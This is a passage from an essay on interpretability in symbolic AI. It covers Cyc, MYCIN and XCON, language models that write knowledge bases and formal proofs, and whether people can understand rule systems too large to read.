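The writer Gwern replied that Cyc might add little to what people could already extract from existing models. Gwern guessed that Cycorp would cost about $25 million and thought the money would achieve more if spent on those models. Byrnes was happy to use any source but wondered how an automatic method would produce labels as precise as "friend in the Quaker sense". By January 2026 he had no particular attachment to Cyc. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that even an excellent collection would go unused or be only marginally better than a mediocre one.

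An older dispute was about whether hand-entered knowledge was worth having at all. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described Lenat as wasting his life on Cyc. Yudkowsky compared words to levers that set a great deal of mental machinery moving when a person uses them. He argued that a programmer who types "apple" into a knowledge base has copied the lever without the machinery. He thought it would be better to build a program that could work out specific facts from general principles.

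The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Cyc's builders would disagree with any of this. He defended Lenat's theory that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people therefore had to enter knowledge by hand until programs could read and ask questions themselves. Hanson expected programs that could use Cyc to appear well before programs that could use ordinary writing.

Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. This is strong evidence that AI didn't need Cyc as a first step, but it doesn't count against Byrnes's plan, in which the network does the computation and Cyc only supplies names for the network's parts.

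### What changes when labour is cheap?

Many of the problems with hand-built systems came from a shortage of skilled labour. Cyc's experts wrote complex rules slowly, Project Halo's teams spent heavily on every textbook page, and builders seldom had time to write down their reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes large models as a very promising way to overcome the bottleneck in acquiring symbolic knowledge. These models can propose rules, or translate a question into logic for a separate reasoner to solve. *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they could also greatly reduce the manual work of filling an ontology from text.

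Language models have become far better at writing formal languages. GPT-3's attempt at CycL, Cyc's formal language, described a date touching a blue object. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that its model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely by itself for 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean, another formal language, and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

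A program can check a mathematical proof, but it can't check most knowledge bases in the same way. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trustworthy program will reject it and make the model try again. No such program can check whether tetracycline discolours children's teeth. A knowledge base may reject a statement that a date touches something, but a false statement about a drug can be well formed. A translation into formal language can also be wrong without breaking any rule of grammar. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of a bottle that contains wine and wine that contains alcohol. If a program used the same relation for both, it might conclude that someone could pour out the alcohol and leave the wine.

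*Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2025) describes a research system with a knowledge base of more than 700,000 facts, derived from the free version of Cyc. In a 2023 experiment, the system read 2,679 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and looked for sentences that resembled examples it had already learned. For instance, a sentence about bees and their stingers helped it extract the fact that male deer have antlers. A small language model then filtered out implausible results. The system produced 976 facts, of which 71.4% were correct, so about 280 were wrong.

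Current models would probably do better, but Nakos and Forbus also describe a problem that accuracy alone won't solve. They had not yet decided how to merge such facts into the main knowledge base, which didn't record where facts came from. If two files contained the same fact and a developer removed one file, the fact disappeared from the knowledge base, even though the other file still contained it. This was only a nuisance while people wrote everything and could correct the files by hand. When a system learns from websites and strangers, its developers need to know which source to distrust if a fact turns out to be false, so they began to record sources.

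People can review rules faster than they can write them. At the speed of Cyc's reviewers, one person could check all 976 facts in under two hours. A million rules would take about 25 person-years, a small fraction of the work that went into Cyc. But the reviewers would judge rules one at a time, so the mail-order firm's padding and export rules would both pass, and the vase would still ship without padding.

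Because their labour is cheap, language models could also do work that builders used to skip, such as writing down the purpose of every rule, rerunning thousands of old cases after each change, and searching for pairs of rules that interfere. McDermott's group spent months reorganising R1, but a model might reorganise a rule base every week. This could make a large rule base much easier to maintain than XCON was, provided the model's notes are correct.

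A false note may be hard to spot. In *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, Krause and Stolzenburg (2024) argued that language models could explain their decisions without formal logic. In their survey, 66% of participants rated GPT-3.5's explanations as good or excellent. In a separate test, the same model got 12 of 30 medical questions wrong, but all its answers were plausible and came with detailed explanations. Later models make far fewer such mistakes, but the result still shows why a reader's approval is weak evidence that a stated reason is true, whether the reason is for an answer or for a rule.

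### Proofs that nobody reads

Formal verification, a method used on ordinary software, is another way to deal with programs too large to read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). At one line a second, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them.

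Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program has checked every step. A user has to understand only what they establish and what they assume. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where existing tests feed data into a library. They establish that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program being verified will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

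That is a stronger guarantee than testing could ever provide. But a library for opening photographs could satisfy it and still show every picture upside down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing what to prove and how to model the program. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the simpler point that verification requires having a property to verify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", since systems that carry it can still have bugs.

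The same approach would work well for some faults in rule systems. The mail-order firm could state that no fragile parcel may be marked ready until it is in a padded box. A program could check this for every possible parcel and would find the unpadded vase at once, even if nobody had compared the two rules. The firm would be less likely to catch the batteries that wait until Monday for a van they don't need, because someone would first have to think of forbidding such delays.

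MYCIN's advice on cholera is a harder case for formal proof. The builders might have proved that the program always recommends a drug for every dangerous organism it identifies. Advice to give tetracycline alone would meet that requirement, but the patient could still die of fluid loss. To add a requirement that treatment replace lost fluid, the builders would have needed the same medical knowledge that the rules lacked.

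Proving a property of a system lets people predict one aspect of its behaviour with great confidence, without reading the system. For safety, this may often be more useful than being able to read every rule. But it differs from understanding the whole system, because someone who knows a hundred such properties may have no idea what the system will do in a case that none of them covers.

### Could machine-written rules outgrow their readers faster?

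If people struggled with rules they had slowly written themselves, they may do worse with rules that a machine writes by the million. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of how quickly machines could write more than people can read. It has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each of the 129 pages in the first human proof. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a computer-checked proof also has to include results that a mathematician can cite. Even so, no group of people could have read the lines as fast as Claude wrote them.

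Length matters less in a proof than it would in a knowledge base. Once the checker has accepted a proof, its users can ignore how each step works. In a knowledge base, any assertion may change an answer, as the one about Vitoria did for Fred, so a longer knowledge base gives people more to get wrong even when every entry is well formed.

However, machines could also shorten rule bases, as McDermott's group did with R1. A language model could constantly look for ways to do this. The shorter version might not be quicker to read, though, if it relied on new concepts like those that slowed Lage's volunteers.

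*Research Agenda* proposes learning a symbolic model of the world from data, and acknowledges that understanding the model would still take a lot of reading. The goal is a model that people could interpret, though doing so would be something like understanding "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. The model should have a clear hierarchy so that readers can go straight to one subject. Teams do learn their way around very large programs, but it takes them years, and XCON's new maintainers needed about a year to learn a much smaller one. If the proposal worked, specialists could answer questions about an AI system that nobody can answer now, but most users would depend on those specialists.

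### How learned programs differ from hand-built rules

The builders of MYCIN, XCON and Cyc started with concepts people already had. They named a concept, such as "backplane" or "meningitis", and then wrote down what they knew about it. A learning program finds a useful pattern first, and someone has to name it afterwards. The name may fit every example that person checked and still be wrong elsewhere. Names in hand-built programs could also be misleading, but the people who chose them knew what they had meant.

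A hand-written rule also had to be simple enough for someone to think of and put into words. That limited how strange any one part of the system could be, even when no one could understand the whole system. A learned rule has no such limit unless its developers impose one. It might combine 40 measurements in a way no physician would recognise, and be more accurate as a result.

Clancey could ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules what they had intended. That isn't possible with a learned program, because nobody wrote its rules. This may matter less than it seems, since Clancey's physicians often couldn't justify their own rules. Developers can also study a learned program in ways that would have been impractical in 1980, such as removing a rule, running a million cases overnight and seeing which answers change.

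Hand-built rules also only partly show how much a symbolic system needs to contain. XCON required thousands of rules for one company's computers, and Cyc's tens of millions of assertions still left gaps. Everyday knowledge may be a vast collection of loosely connected details, in which case a symbolic version would be enormous in any notation. Or there may be compact principles that nobody managed to put into words, which a learning program could find. A symbolic successor would be much easier to understand if such principles exist and people could learn them by reading them.
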